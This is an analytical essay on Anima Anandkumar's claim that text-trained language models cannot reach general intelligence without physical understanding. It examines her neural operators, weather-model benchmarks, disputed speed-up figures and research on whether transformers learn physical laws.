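# Anima Anandkumar's argument that language models alone cannot reach general intelligence

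## What Anandkumar claims about language models and AGI

Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), argues that AI trained only on text cannot become generally intelligent, because general intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world. She has also been principal scientist at Amazon Web Services and senior director of AI research at the chip designer Nvidia. She is best known for neural operators, which are neural networks that map one continuous function to another and so can work at any resolution. According to Caltech's *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*, she used them to train the first high-resolution AI weather model, which leading weather agencies now run. *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list* (Kumar, 2026) reports that she joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory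 Board in March 2026.

Her argument concerns large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and developers usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most use a design called the transformer, which lets the network compare every piece of the input with every other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but Anandkumar defines it differently.

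Anandkumar argues that language models lack simulation, which means computing how a physical system will behave instead of building it and measuring. Engineers usually simulate by solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in space to how it changes in time. These equations describe fluid flow, heat and waves. A world model is a broader concept than a simulation, since it refers to any model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Language models are the familiar example, but the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words* describes two scientific ones, Walrus and AION-1, trained on data from many experiments or research areas instead of a single problem.

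### The argument and its premises

Anandkumar made her most direct statement about AGI in Nasscom's *AI in Scientific Discovery & Ethics*, an interview with Sangeeta Gupta of Nasscom, India's technology trade association. Asked where she stood on AGI and superintelligence, she said that the idea of a purely language-based AGI is flawed and that "there is no AGI without understanding the physical world". The interview is undated, but she mentions the Pasadena wildfires and a speech on "physical AI" by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both from January 2025, which places the interview early that year.

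Anandkumar argues that a system built on language alone is not AGI. People want AI to serve human needs, and to do that it has to reason, design and model in the physical world. Chatbots lack experience of that world, and she attributes many of their logical errors to this lack.

Anandkumar's argument depends heavily on her premise about human needs, which is partly a definition of general intelligence. What people want from AI is a separate question from what counts as general intelligence. Someone who defines AGI as competence at desk work could accept everything she says about physics and still apply the term to a text-trained system. Anandkumar herself complained in the same answer that the definition of AGI is "all over the place".

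Her premise has some force even on the usual definition of AGI, since designing an aircraft wing is an intellectual task that people perform. But engineers use simulation software to do it rather than computing turbulent flow in their heads. If the premise means only that AGI must be able to solve physical design problems by some method, including running existing software, it is hard to deny, but it does not exclude language models that can use such software. If it means that the simulation must happen inside the model, it excludes those language models, but also humans. Anandkumar has not said explicitly which she means, though her examples mostly suggest the stricter version.

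She has also described intelligence in other ways. In DataRobot's *Anima Anandkumar* (2021), she called it "the ability to learn and adapt to different environments, to any changes". Her counterexample was a robot that can dance and do backflips because someone programmed it to, but learns nothing by watching others. This definition does not require a grasp of fluid dynamics. In Shaastra's *Teaching physics to AI* (August 2024), she stressed robustness. She said that the bar for intelligence keeps moving, and that whether a chatbot passes for human depends on how many questions the tester may ask. Under hostile probing, she said, even sophisticated chatbots fail simple common-sense questions. Adaptability, robustness and physical understanding are compatible requirements, but a system could meet one and fail another, and only physical understanding bears specifically on the choice between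 text and physics.

### Three claims about data, architecture and tests

The sentence "language models alone cannot reach AGI" can cover several different claims, and Anandkumar has made at least three of them.

One of Anandkumar's claims is that text contains too little of what a model needs to predict physical events, so models should also be trained on observations and simulations. This is not an objection to transformers, since a transformer trained on enough physical data would meet the requirement.

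Another of her arguments is about architecture. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Anandkumar (2026) calls transformers "ill-equipped" for phenomena that span many scales, because they assume inputs and outputs of fixed size. She went further in Latent Space's *We have foundation models for language, not for physics* in August 2026, saying that industrial simulations need a context length (the number of pieces of data a model takes in at once) of hundreds of billions or even a trillion, and that for a transformer at that scale "all of the world's compute will not be enough". If she is right, better data would not help. But her claim is about feeding a whole physical field into the network, which a language model can avoid by writing and running a simulation program.

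Anandkumar also told Nasscom that high test scores can overstate a model's ability when its training data closely resemble the test, as she thinks happened with some mathematical problems. This is a reason to distrust such scores as evidence for AGI, but it does not show that text-trained models lack the ability being tested. It would apply equally to a physics model tested on flows much like those in its training set.

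Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. If a language model designed a working device with the help of simulation software, that would be evidence against the data claim as a bar to AGI, but not against the architecture claim, which is about simulating physics inside a network. A transformer that simulated large flows accurately would be evidence against the architecture claim but not the data claim. Neither result would show whether test scores are trustworthy.

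### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

Anandkumar had already raised this theme in an August episode of ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery. She said that text and image generators were still "in the creative realm" and came with no guarantee that their output was physically valid. For example, a model might draw a fashionable shoe that nobody could comfortably wear. She gave climate as a harder case. No data exist from the future, so a model predicting the weather under new levels of carbon dioxide has to extrapolate, which means giving correct answers for cases unlike those in its training data. She argued that it needs the equations of physics to do this: "we cannot escape physics". She closed by hoping for one universal foundation model for the sciences. The following February, Anandkumar (2024) presented a foundation model for science and engineering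 to the US National AI Advisory Committee.

Anandkumar brought the case to a wider public in her April 2024 TED talk, *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds* (Anandkumar, 2024). If asked for a better aircraft wing, ChatGPT may suggest or even draw one, but nobody can tell from the answer whether the wing would fly. According to VoiceTube's captions, she said that language models hallucinate "because they have no physical grounding", and that they can help with ideas but not with "the hard part of science", the simulation that could replace laboratory experiments. She closed by promising to scale up neural operators until they enable "general intelligence with universal physical understanding".

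Anandkumar's explanation of hallucination was too broad. No amount of knowledge about fluid dynamics would stop a chatbot from inventing a court case or a date of birth. Four months later, in the Shaastra interview, she called the lack of physical understanding "one source" of hallucination, which is easier to defend.

Her most vivid examples also come from that interview, and they set quite different standards. She says a language model can offer theories of tennis but cannot play, may consult a weather app for tomorrow's forecast but cannot "internally simulate" the atmosphere, and will offer interesting aircraft wing designs that mostly would not work. Tennis requires a body, and many people can play it. Wing design requires a way of checking ideas, which an engineer gets from software and wind tunnels. No human can forecast the weather by internal simulation, and people also consult weather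 apps. The weather example is therefore fair evidence that language models have limits, but it is the weakest of the three as evidence that they fall short of *general* intelligence in the usual sense of matching people.

After the Nasscom interview in early 2025, Anandkumar returned to the wing example later that year in New India Abroad's *Indian American professor Anima Anandkumar on developing AI for new scientific discoveries*. By then she granted that AI had become good at understanding scientific text and could point to the relevant equations, but said it could not get from the equations to a working design. She also said AI tools were taking over many standard programming tasks, while truly unsolved problems would stay with human experts for some time.

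The *Daedalus* essay, from the Winter/Spring 2026 issue, is her fullest written account and the one in which she concedes the most. Anandkumar accepts that language models have reached gold-medal level in major mathematics contests and have changed how many people write software. (In 2023 she had been "pretty sure" that ChatGPT would not easily solve the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology, because its problems demanded deep understanding.) She also accepts that "AI scientists", systems built on language models to propose and pursue hypotheses, have had some success in predicting chemical syntheses and finding new uses for existing drugs. She concludes only that language models "are not the complete answer" to scientific discovery, because the bottleneck is experiments rather than ideas.

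She also criticizes models trained on physical data. All purely data-driven AI, she writes, struggles to extrapolate and tends to be overconfident, and some of its early successes may come from luck or from similarity to the training data. Predictions of protein structure get worse for proteins outside the training set, and some AI weather models miss storms so rare that the historical record contains none. Her mature position is therefore that models need known laws and symmetries built in, as well as training on measurements rather than text.

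In August 2026 Anandkumar put the position more philosophically, telling Reuters, "Putting physics at the center is a nature-centric view," in contrast to a language-centred view of intelligence that has humans at the centre (Dastin, *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*). This is slightly at odds with the Nasscom interview, where she based the case for physical understanding on serving human needs. The two can be reconciled, since the Nasscom remark is about what AI is for and the Reuters remark is about what it should learn from. But a nature-centred standard moves further from the ordinary meaning of AGI, which is measured against human abilities.

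The autumn interviews added little. In Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), from 28 October, she said that "just language-based AI" lacks physical grounding and the ability "to simulate innately" what an experiment would show. The word "innately" again suggests the stricter version of her premise. Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026) reports that, at a summit in Delhi on 12 November, she predicted consequential breakthroughs from scientific discoveries within a few years, with AI connecting several disciplines. Hindustan Times' *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI's story in science* (2026) reports that she stressed accuracy as well as speed and spoke of modelling from atomic to cosmological scales.

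Anandkumar's central claim hardly changed over these three years. She held that language models supply ideas and that something else has to establish whether the ideas work. But her estimate of what language models can do short of establishing this rose steadily. Most of her statements are about scientific discovery. General intelligence comes up explicitly in the Nasscom interview and at the end of the TED talk, while the *Daedalus* essay does not mention AGI. The claim that language models cannot do science without experiments or simulations is about science, and it is true of human scientists as well. Concluding from it that language models cannot be AGI requires the additional premise that AGI must contain its own physics.

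### How she differs from LeCun and Li

Two other well-known researchers also think that text is not enough, and both have started companies to build world models. Yann LeCun, who did foundational work on the networks used for image recognition, chairs AMI Labs. In dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), which records a session at an AI summit in India that February, he describes language models as "mostly information retrieval systems", with partial exceptions for code and some mathematics. As evidence, he says that AI can pass the bar exam but no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, and that a house cat handles the physical world better than any computer.

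LeCun rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports that he prefers "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" and regards solving problems one has not trained for as the true mark of intelligence. Anandkumar said something similar in 2021, but the two want very different models of the world. LeCun wants models that work abstractly, as a person planning a trip to Paris thinks about goals and subgoals and ignores individual muscle movements. Anandkumar wants models that capture fine detail, because small eddies can change the path of a hurricane. "This is not intuitive physics," she told Shaastra. If AGI means matching people, LeCun's examples are more relevant, because every toddler already has the ability he is asking for, while no person has the one Anandkumar wants.

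Dastin groups Fei-Fei Li's start-up with LeCun's as an attempt to understand spatial reality better than text-trained AI does. Anandkumar is betting instead on phenomena that the eye cannot see, such as heat inside a chip. She told Nasscom that many digital twins, computer replicas of physical objects, only look good, but that they need to obey the underlying physics. She did not mention Li, but the remark distinguishes her approach from any that starts from images. A convincing picture of a wing in a storm does not help an engineer if the forces on the wing are wrong.

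### Risk and regulation

When Gupta also asked whether she worried about the risks of AI, Anandkumar said her worry over the last few years had been "more to do with regulators getting it very wrong". She argued that AI grew out of open datasets and open code, and that some recent attempts at regulation would make open release untenable. She objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, since AI is not one technology. She also objected to rules that treat a model as dangerous because it is large, since more efficient training keeps shrinking models and larger ones may bring greater benefits.

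She did not connect any of this to her view of AGI, which came up later in the interview. A system can do serious harm without being general, so doubts about AGI would have been a poor reason for less alarm about language models. She does acknowledge some risks. In 2023 she told ACM ByteCast that the ease with which misinformation spreads was "disturbing", and she called for strong guarantees before AI operates on patients. Her objection to size thresholds is reasonable up to a point, but if small models become capable, it might be more sensible to improve the threshold than to have none.

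### Her commercial interest

Anandkumar sells an alternative to language models. She and her husband, the AI infrastructure engineer Benedikt Jenik, started Accelerated Understanding in early 2024, according to Business Standard, and it already works with chip makers she will not name. The company launched publicly on 25 August 2026 with a physics model that uses neural operators instead of a transformer. It says the model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt. Dastin reports that the company hopes to serve robotics, weather forecasting and energy companies with the same model. In chip design it competes with firms that use AI to write programs and reason through text, so the claim that such AI lacks a grasp of physics is also a sales argument.

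She could have pursued a similar idea with far more money. In late 2024 the biotech entrepreneur Vik Bajaj discussed a collaboration with the couple over dinner, and later an offer letter for Project Prometheus, a company backed by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The letter, which Reuters saw, proposed a 35% stake for the two of them and a combined salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. It also outlined more than $2 billion in capital. Anandkumar would have been the company's public face and owned its scientific vision. The couple turned down the offer and kept building on their own, and Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026. Their refusal suggests confidence in her own company, but it is not evidence about language models.

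Her views predate her company, Accelerated Understanding, which began months after the ACM interview came out. From the TED talk onwards she has made her argument as a founder, but her audiences could not always know that. Gupta introduced her as a Caltech professor, and the author's note to the *Daedalus* essay lists Caltech, Nvidia and Amazon but not her company, which had not yet launched.

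## Neural operators and the claim that physics needs a different network

Anandkumar's company and her claim about architecture both depend on neural operators. She told Shaastra that inventing them was "more of an accident". She and her colleagues had asked the applied mathematicians Andrew Stuart and Kaushik Bhattacharya for a general way to describe physical phenomena, and the answer was partial differential equations. A network that could learn to solve these equations would be useful in many fields.

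### From an equation to a network

Heat in a metal rod is one of the simplest cases. The equation links the rate at which each point warms or cools to the temperature on either side of it, so a point colder than its surroundings warms up. A conventional solver divides the rod into a grid, works out the differences between neighbouring points and moves forward in small time steps. Finer grids are more accurate but need much more computation. For air or water flowing in three dimensions, halving the spacing means eight times as many points, and the solver usually has to halve its time step too to stay stable, so the work increases 16 times. A grid ten times finer needs about 10,000 times the work. Anandkumar writes in *Daedalus* that global climate models still cannot resolve clouds, and that doing so with current methods would take several orders of magnitude more computing than is available.

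A neural operator learns from solved examples instead. The idea comes from linear equations, in which separate effects simply add up. If someone warms a single point of the rod, the heat spreads into a bump. Any starting temperature is a collection of such points, so the later temperature is the sum of their bumps, each scaled by how warm its point was at the start:

u(x) = ∫ κ(x, y) a(y) dy

Here a(y) is the input at point y, u(x) is the solution at point x, and κ(x, y), the kernel, gives how strongly the input at y affects the solution at x. Mathematicians can write down the kernel for some equations. A neural operator learns it from pairs of inputs and solutions. The equations for turbulent air are nonlinear, so one integral is not enough. The network therefore stacks several layers, each a learned integral followed by a simple nonlinear function. Ordinary neural networks similarly alternate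 matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions.

Computing such an integral directly means pairing every point with every other, which is slow. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, a team that included Anandkumar, found a cheaper way. They assumed that the influence of y on x depends only on the displacement between them. The integral then becomes a simple multiplication once the data are written as a sum of waves. Each layer computes

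v_next(x) = s(W v(x) + F⁻¹(R F v)(x))

In this formula, v(x) is the list of numbers that the network holds at point x. The Fourier transform F rewrites v as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The layer drops those above a cutoff, and R is a table of learned weights with one matrix for each remaining frequency. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into values at points. W is a learned matrix that acts on each point separately, and s is the nonlinear function. A small network prepares the input before the first layer, and another converts the last layer's output into the answer. Li and colleagues used four layers between these two networks.

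The formula doesn't depend on the number of grid points. R applies to waves, and a wave that fits three times across the domain is the same wave whether it is sampled at 64 points or 256. W and s apply to one point at a time. Li and colleagues trained a network on fluid flows with 64 × 64 points and 20 time steps, then ran it without retraining at 256 × 256 points and 80 steps.

Anandkumar compares this to vector graphics, which stay sharp when enlarged. The comparison is a little generous, since a vector file contains the exact shape, while the network has only what it learned in training. In the 2020 experiments, R kept only 12 frequencies in each dimension. The error over a whole flow was below 1% for a fairly viscous fluid, but 8% for a more turbulent one with a tenth of the viscosity. The fast version of the transform also needs an evenly spaced grid. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks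 and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) describes the method as particularly effective on periodic domains, where whatever leaves one side re-enters on the other.

### Training on equations, data or both

The Fourier neural operator of 2020 learned from data alone, without being given the equation. A physics-informed neural network instead learns from the equation and needs no solved examples. It represents a single solution, and training reduces a loss that measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation. But every new wing shape or starting condition requires a new training run, and many runs never converge. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports that good accuracy usually takes hours to days on problems that a standard solver finishes within minutes. Anandkumar also criticizes the method.

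She prefers a physics-informed neural operator, which learns from both data and the equation. Training uses examples from coarse simulations, which need little compute, and tests the network's output against the equation on a finer grid. The equation can then supply detail that the data lack, so in principle the network can become more accurate than the simulations that trained it. This part of her programme best fits her view that purely data-driven AI cannot extrapolate.

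### The context-length argument in numbers

Anandkumar told Latent Space that industrial scale begins at a few hundred grid points per dimension. Suppose a simulation has 400 points in each of three dimensions, 1,000 time steps and five variables (pressure, temperature and three components of velocity). That makes 400³ × 1,000 × 5, or about 3.2 × 10¹¹ values. A transformer with full attention compares every value with every other, or about 10²³ pairs in each layer. A fast Fourier transform of the same data takes about 10¹³ steps, roughly eight billion times fewer.

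Her remark that all the world's compute would not be enough is an exaggeration for a single pass. If each comparison takes 1,000 arithmetic operations and a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 chips could compute one layer in about 12 days. But training requires many thousands of passes through dozens of layers, so she is right that nobody could train such a transformer.

In practice, however, a model can predict each time step from the last instead of taking in all 1,000 at once, and it can group neighbouring points into patches. With patches of 8 × 8 × 8 points, one time step of this simulation becomes 125,000 patches, fewer than the million or so tokens (pieces of text) that leading language models accept. Each patch contains 2,560 numbers, no more than large transformers already use to represent one token. Full attention then compares about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ pairs per layer, which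 is routine. But the patch size ties the model to one resolution, which was Anandkumar's other objection.

Sparse attention reduces the computation further by comparing each patch only with its neighbours and a few distant patches. This often suits physics, because most disturbances travel only a short way in one time step. Pressure in slow-moving water is an exception, because in the standard equations it adjusts everywhere at once. A sparse model therefore also needs a way to pass information over long distances.

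Anandkumar's essay weakens the contrast as well. She writes that a network can learn the kernel through graphs, Fourier transforms or attention, and she lists a Transformer Neural Operator among the designs that work at any resolution. One can view attention as an integral whose kernel depends on the data at both points. The Fourier layer's kernel doesn't depend on the data, which makes the layer faster. Her argument about computation therefore applies only to full attention over individual values, and her argument about resolution only to transformers with a fixed grid, so neither rules out using transformers for physics.

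### Weather forecasting as a test

Weather is the fairest available test of the architecture claim, because several kinds of network have learned from the same historical record and forecast the same storms. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), which Anandkumar co-authored, describes a neural operator that forecasts weather without using attention. Some of its layers apply small local filters, and others use spherical harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier waves on a globe. The team got the best forecasts with four local layers for every spherical-harmonic layer.

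The model takes the state of the atmosphere on a quarter-degree grid, adds random noise and predicts the state six hours later. Different noise produces different plausible forecasts, which together form an ensemble. The training data covers 1980 to 2016 and comes from ERA5, the European weather centre's reconstruction of past weather. The loss measures the ensemble's accuracy at each point and across wavelengths but contains no equation of motion. The model is therefore not physics-informed in the sense of the previous section, though its design respects the symmetry of the sphere. Anandkumar correctly argues in her essay that ERA5 already combines observations with physics, but this applies equally to every rival model trained on ERA5.

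In tests on weather from 2020, FourCastNet 3 beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble and almost matched GenCast, a Google DeepMind model. GenCast uses diffusion, in which a transformer starts from noise and refines it into a forecast in repeated steps. FourCastNet 3 produces a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one chip, whereas GenCast takes eight minutes and gives half as many time steps.

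FourCastNet 3 also remains stable and sharp for 60 days. Bonev and colleagues found that GenCast and a version of AIFS, the European centre's AI model, accumulate small-scale noise over long forecasts. AIFS combines a graph network, which passes information between connected points, with a transformer. In *Daedalus*, Anandkumar makes the stronger claim that other AI weather models blow up over long runs. Such noise can precede a blow-up in traditional models, but it is a milder fault. Bonev and colleagues concede that transformers and graph networks are competitive for forecasts of up to about two weeks, and that the leading models perform similarly over that range.

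In an outside comparison, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FourCastNet 3 on tropical cyclones against GenCast and the European ensemble, and found it slightly behind. They scored each system by how much probability it gave to the place where the storm actually went. They also tested FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model that combines four separately trained networks, but on different storms and after extra training on more recent data, so its results are not directly comparable with FourCastNet 3's.

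| Storms | System | Type | Share of storms on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 storms, 2021–2023 | GenCast | Diffusion | 48% |
| | FourCastNet 3 | Neural operator | 29% |
| | European ensemble | Physics equations | 23% |
| 41 storms, 2025 | FGN | Four combined networks | 59% |
| | GenCast, operational version | Diffusion | 34% |
| | European ensemble | Physics equations | 7% |

In a direct comparison, GenCast beat FourCastNet 3 on 62% of storms. Its errors near cyclones were 3–5% lower for most of the forecast, compared with about 1% lower worldwide. FourCastNet 3 had an important advantage in that it underestimated peak winds by less for roughly the first six days. Chalumeau and colleagues did not test AIFS.

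Recent evidence also mostly goes against Anandkumar's view that forecasting hurricanes requires fine detail. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones uses even coarser input than other global models. Yet *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's track forecasts gain more than a day of lead time over those of the best global models, and that it predicts intensity better than specialised high-resolution models.

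A neural operator offers advantages in speed and long-range stability, but transformers have also proved capable of forecasting weather. That may not hold for much larger problems. FourCastNet 3 and its competitors handle about a million grid points per variable and predict one step at a time, so none of them has been tested at the context lengths in Anandkumar's argument.

### Storms missing from the training data

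If the architecture itself helped a model represent physics more accurately, it should also help the model predict events unlike any in its training data. Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such events artificially in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used the original FourCastNet, a hybrid that replaces the ordinary attention in a vision transformer with a Fourier operator.

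They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they removed every sample with very low pressure anywhere in the tropics, which roughly meant every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. For a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They removed strong storms only from the western Pacific for a fourth version and only from the North Atlantic for a fifth. The team trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

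The version trained without strong cyclones forecast them badly. Its storms began to intensify but stopped near the strength of the strongest ones in its training data. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than that, the model predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying on it would have expected a moderate storm instead of a devastating one, with no sign that anything was wrong. The control version did nearly as well as the fully trained one, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

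The version trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest storms about as well as the others. Tracks depend largely on background winds, which are not rare. The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better, so the model had learned something about intense cyclones that carried over between oceans.

Anandkumar cites this study in *Daedalus* as a reason to build more physics into AI, but its results only weakly support that remedy. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecast winds and pressures balanced each other as physics requires. Near the storm's centre they did not, but the fully trained model broke the balance about as badly as the one that failed. The failure therefore had more to do with the missing examples than with the imbalance. Sun and colleagues think it more promising to add strong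 artificial storms from physics-based models to the training data. That would support Anandkumar's argument for training on simulations, but not her argument for a particular network.

Other architectures behave similarly. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai almost twice the heaviest 12-hour rainfall in the training data for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) that AIFS and the graph network GraphCast forecast the storm well up to eight days ahead. The models seem to have learned from comparable storms elsewhere, and the team found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. Conventional solvers may still have an advantage with truly new events. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites work by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues in which physics-based models outperformed AI on record-breaking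 extremes.

### How large the speed-ups are

Anandkumar writes in *Daedalus* that neural operators run four to six orders of magnitude faster than numerical solvers in many areas. Claims of this size are common in the field. McGreivy and Hakim, two plasma physicists at Princeton, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluids, and they found that the comparison was unfair in 60 of them (79%). These comparisons either used an inefficient solver or timed a highly accurate solver against a less accurate network, when the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy.

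The Fourier neural operator paper was the most cited of the 76. Li and colleagues had reported a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude, based on 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for the solver. McGreivy and Hakim used a more efficient solver on a 7 × 7 grid and found that the network was only 7 times faster, even though it ran on a graphics chip and the solver ran on a laptop processor. The speed-up for a physics-informed neural operator from the same group also fell, from about 1,000 times to 7. Still, the stronger solver beat the network in seven of the ten papers that McGreivy and Hakim retested, and two of the three exceptions came from Anandkumar's group.

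McGreivy and Hakim invited every paper's authors to point out mistakes. They received 15 replies, of which seven agreed with them and six disagreed, and they changed seven of their entries as a result. Anandkumar's essay, published more than a year later, does not cite their study.

The review excluded weather, where the gains are larger but depend heavily on how they are measured. Anandkumar credits FourCastNet with being tens of thousands of times faster than traditional models. Bonev and colleagues report a speedup of about 60 times for FourCastNet 3, comparing one minute on one chip with about an hour on 96 conventional processors. Counting total processor time would raise the figure to nearly 6,000, but the traditional model also runs on a much finer grid. Training FourCastNet 3 also took about 90,000 chip-hours. A weather centre that issues large ensembles every day can save enough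 computing time to make up for the training, but an engineer with a few dozen designs to test might not.

Neural operators also have attractions besides speed. Engineers can follow a neural operator's gradients from a desired result back to a better design, and McGreivy and Hakim did not examine problems of that kind.

### The 5-trillion-point test

Anandkumar's company has made the most ambitious claim about scale, that its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in one prompt. According to Dastin, that is about 5 million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google can take in. This is evidence that the company can spread a huge input over many machines and that the computation its network needs does not become unmanageable, as it would with full attention. It supports the part of the architecture claim that concerns computation.

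A prompt of 5 trillion data points is little evidence of understanding. Dastin's report gives the size of the input but no error figures, and a field of 5 trillion identical values would make an equally long prompt. Data points are also not comparable with text tokens. The temperature at one grid point is usually almost the same as at the next, so most values in a fine grid add very little information, while a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A network can also take in 5 trillion values without relating each one to every other. With the settings of the 2020 paper, a Fourier layer in three dimensions would use only 1,728 frequencies to combine information from distant points. The company's network may work differently, since Dastin describes it only as a more generally capable form of neural operator. A more informative test would compare its errors with those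 of a good conventional solver given the same amount of computation, on problems unlike those in its training data.

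## Whether a language model can learn or look up the physics it needs

Anandkumar's strongest reason for distrusting text concerns the testing of ideas rather than network design. She argues in *Daedalus* that science already has enough ideas, and that the time and cost of testing them hold it back. An AI system that produces hypotheses without any sign of which ones work only adds to the number that need testing. She thinks AI will help most by reducing the need for experiments. To do that, it must make proposals that have a good chance of working in the physical world, and she doubts that it can learn to do so from text alone.

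### Experiments as the bottleneck

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 works. A laboratory then needs about 1,000 experiments for each success, and more proposals of the same quality don't change that. Now suppose a simulator passes 90% of the good proposals and 1% of the bad ones. About one in 12 of those that pass will work, so the laboratory needs about 12 experiments for each success instead of 1,000.

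This is a strong argument for simulation, but the simulator can be separate from the system that makes the proposals. A language model could also help without any simulator by making better proposals. If one in 100 worked instead of one in 1,000, finding a successful one would take about a tenth as many experiments. The haystack objection applies only to a model that adds ideas without improving their average quality.

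Anandkumar's best example is a medical catheter. Bacteria can swim up the tube into the body, and her team wanted to stop them by placing triangular shapes inside the tube. She told Business Standard that the physics makes it hard to work out how different shapes will change the flow. The team used a neural operator to simulate the density of bacteria in the fluid and help design the shapes, and 3D-printed a catheter only at the end. By her account, a single set of physical experiments then showed a hundredfold fall in bacterial contamination.

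The catheter shows how simulation can replace rounds of trial and error, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of language models. Flow in a tube obeys known equations, so a language model could also compare the shapes by running a conventional solver, though this would be slower.

Anandkumar's example of failure is the announcement that AI had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. She writes that experiments later showed many of the materials did not function as predicted. But the structures came from GNoME, a Google DeepMind network that learned from quantum-mechanical calculations rather than text. GNoME predicted whether a crystal would be stable, and a stable material isn't necessarily useful. Evidently, a model trained on physics can also add to the list of candidates without identifying the useful ones.

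### What models learn from text and other data

The opposing case starts from the fact that text contains most of the known laws of physics. Textbooks, papers and public code include the equations of fluid flow, the measured properties of many materials and complete programs for solving the equations. Text doesn't include measurements that nobody wrote down or solutions that nobody has computed.

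"Text-trained" also describes the leading models less well than it did in 2023. They now learn from images, and some learn from audio and video. Developers also train them on tasks in which a computer runs their code and checks the result. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that combining such sources will not produce AGI. In his view, combining them copies the concepts people have formed instead of teaching a system to form its own. Anandkumar could add that a photograph shows the surface of a wing but not the pressure on it.

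Early evidence that a network can learn more than patterns of symbols came from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves and found that they could work out the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding for language models, in which a suitable projection of the internal numbers produced a map of the world.

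Spiegel objects that a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, whereas no description completely determines the physical world. He also cites a later analysis in which the Othello network relied on shortcuts that fail in some games. One shortcut treated square B4 as empty if nobody had played there before someone played A4.

A stricter test is whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in unfamiliar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. The team then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

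F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had picked up the law from orbits should have needed few examples. Instead, its forces were poor even for our own solar system. When the team searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, most of them built from nested sines and cosines. The same search found Newton's law all five times for a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

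For our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter. In another version, they used pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The network failed both times, which largely answers the objection that no network could learn a planet's mass from its orbit because the mass barely affects the orbit around a much heavier sun.

This result supports Anandkumar's warning about purely data-driven AI, but it does not show that text is the problem, because the network learned from simulated physical data, the kind of training she recommends.

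Liu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the set-up. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the transformer received. With 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits. They encoded the force less well (an R² of about 0.9). With two positions, they encoded the force almost exactly (an R² of 0.999). Two positions are enough because, over a short interval, Newton's equation determines the next position from the current and previous ones.

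A transformer can therefore learn a Newtonian force from data if its design steers it towards one. This fits Anandkumar's view that models need some built-in structure, but not her view that they need a different kind of network. The ellipse-fitting version made better long-range predictions than the force-based one because it handled noise better. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force-based version would still work in situations very unlike the training data, but they did not test this. Their planets also moved more simply than Vafa's, each following an idealised orbit around a fixed sun.

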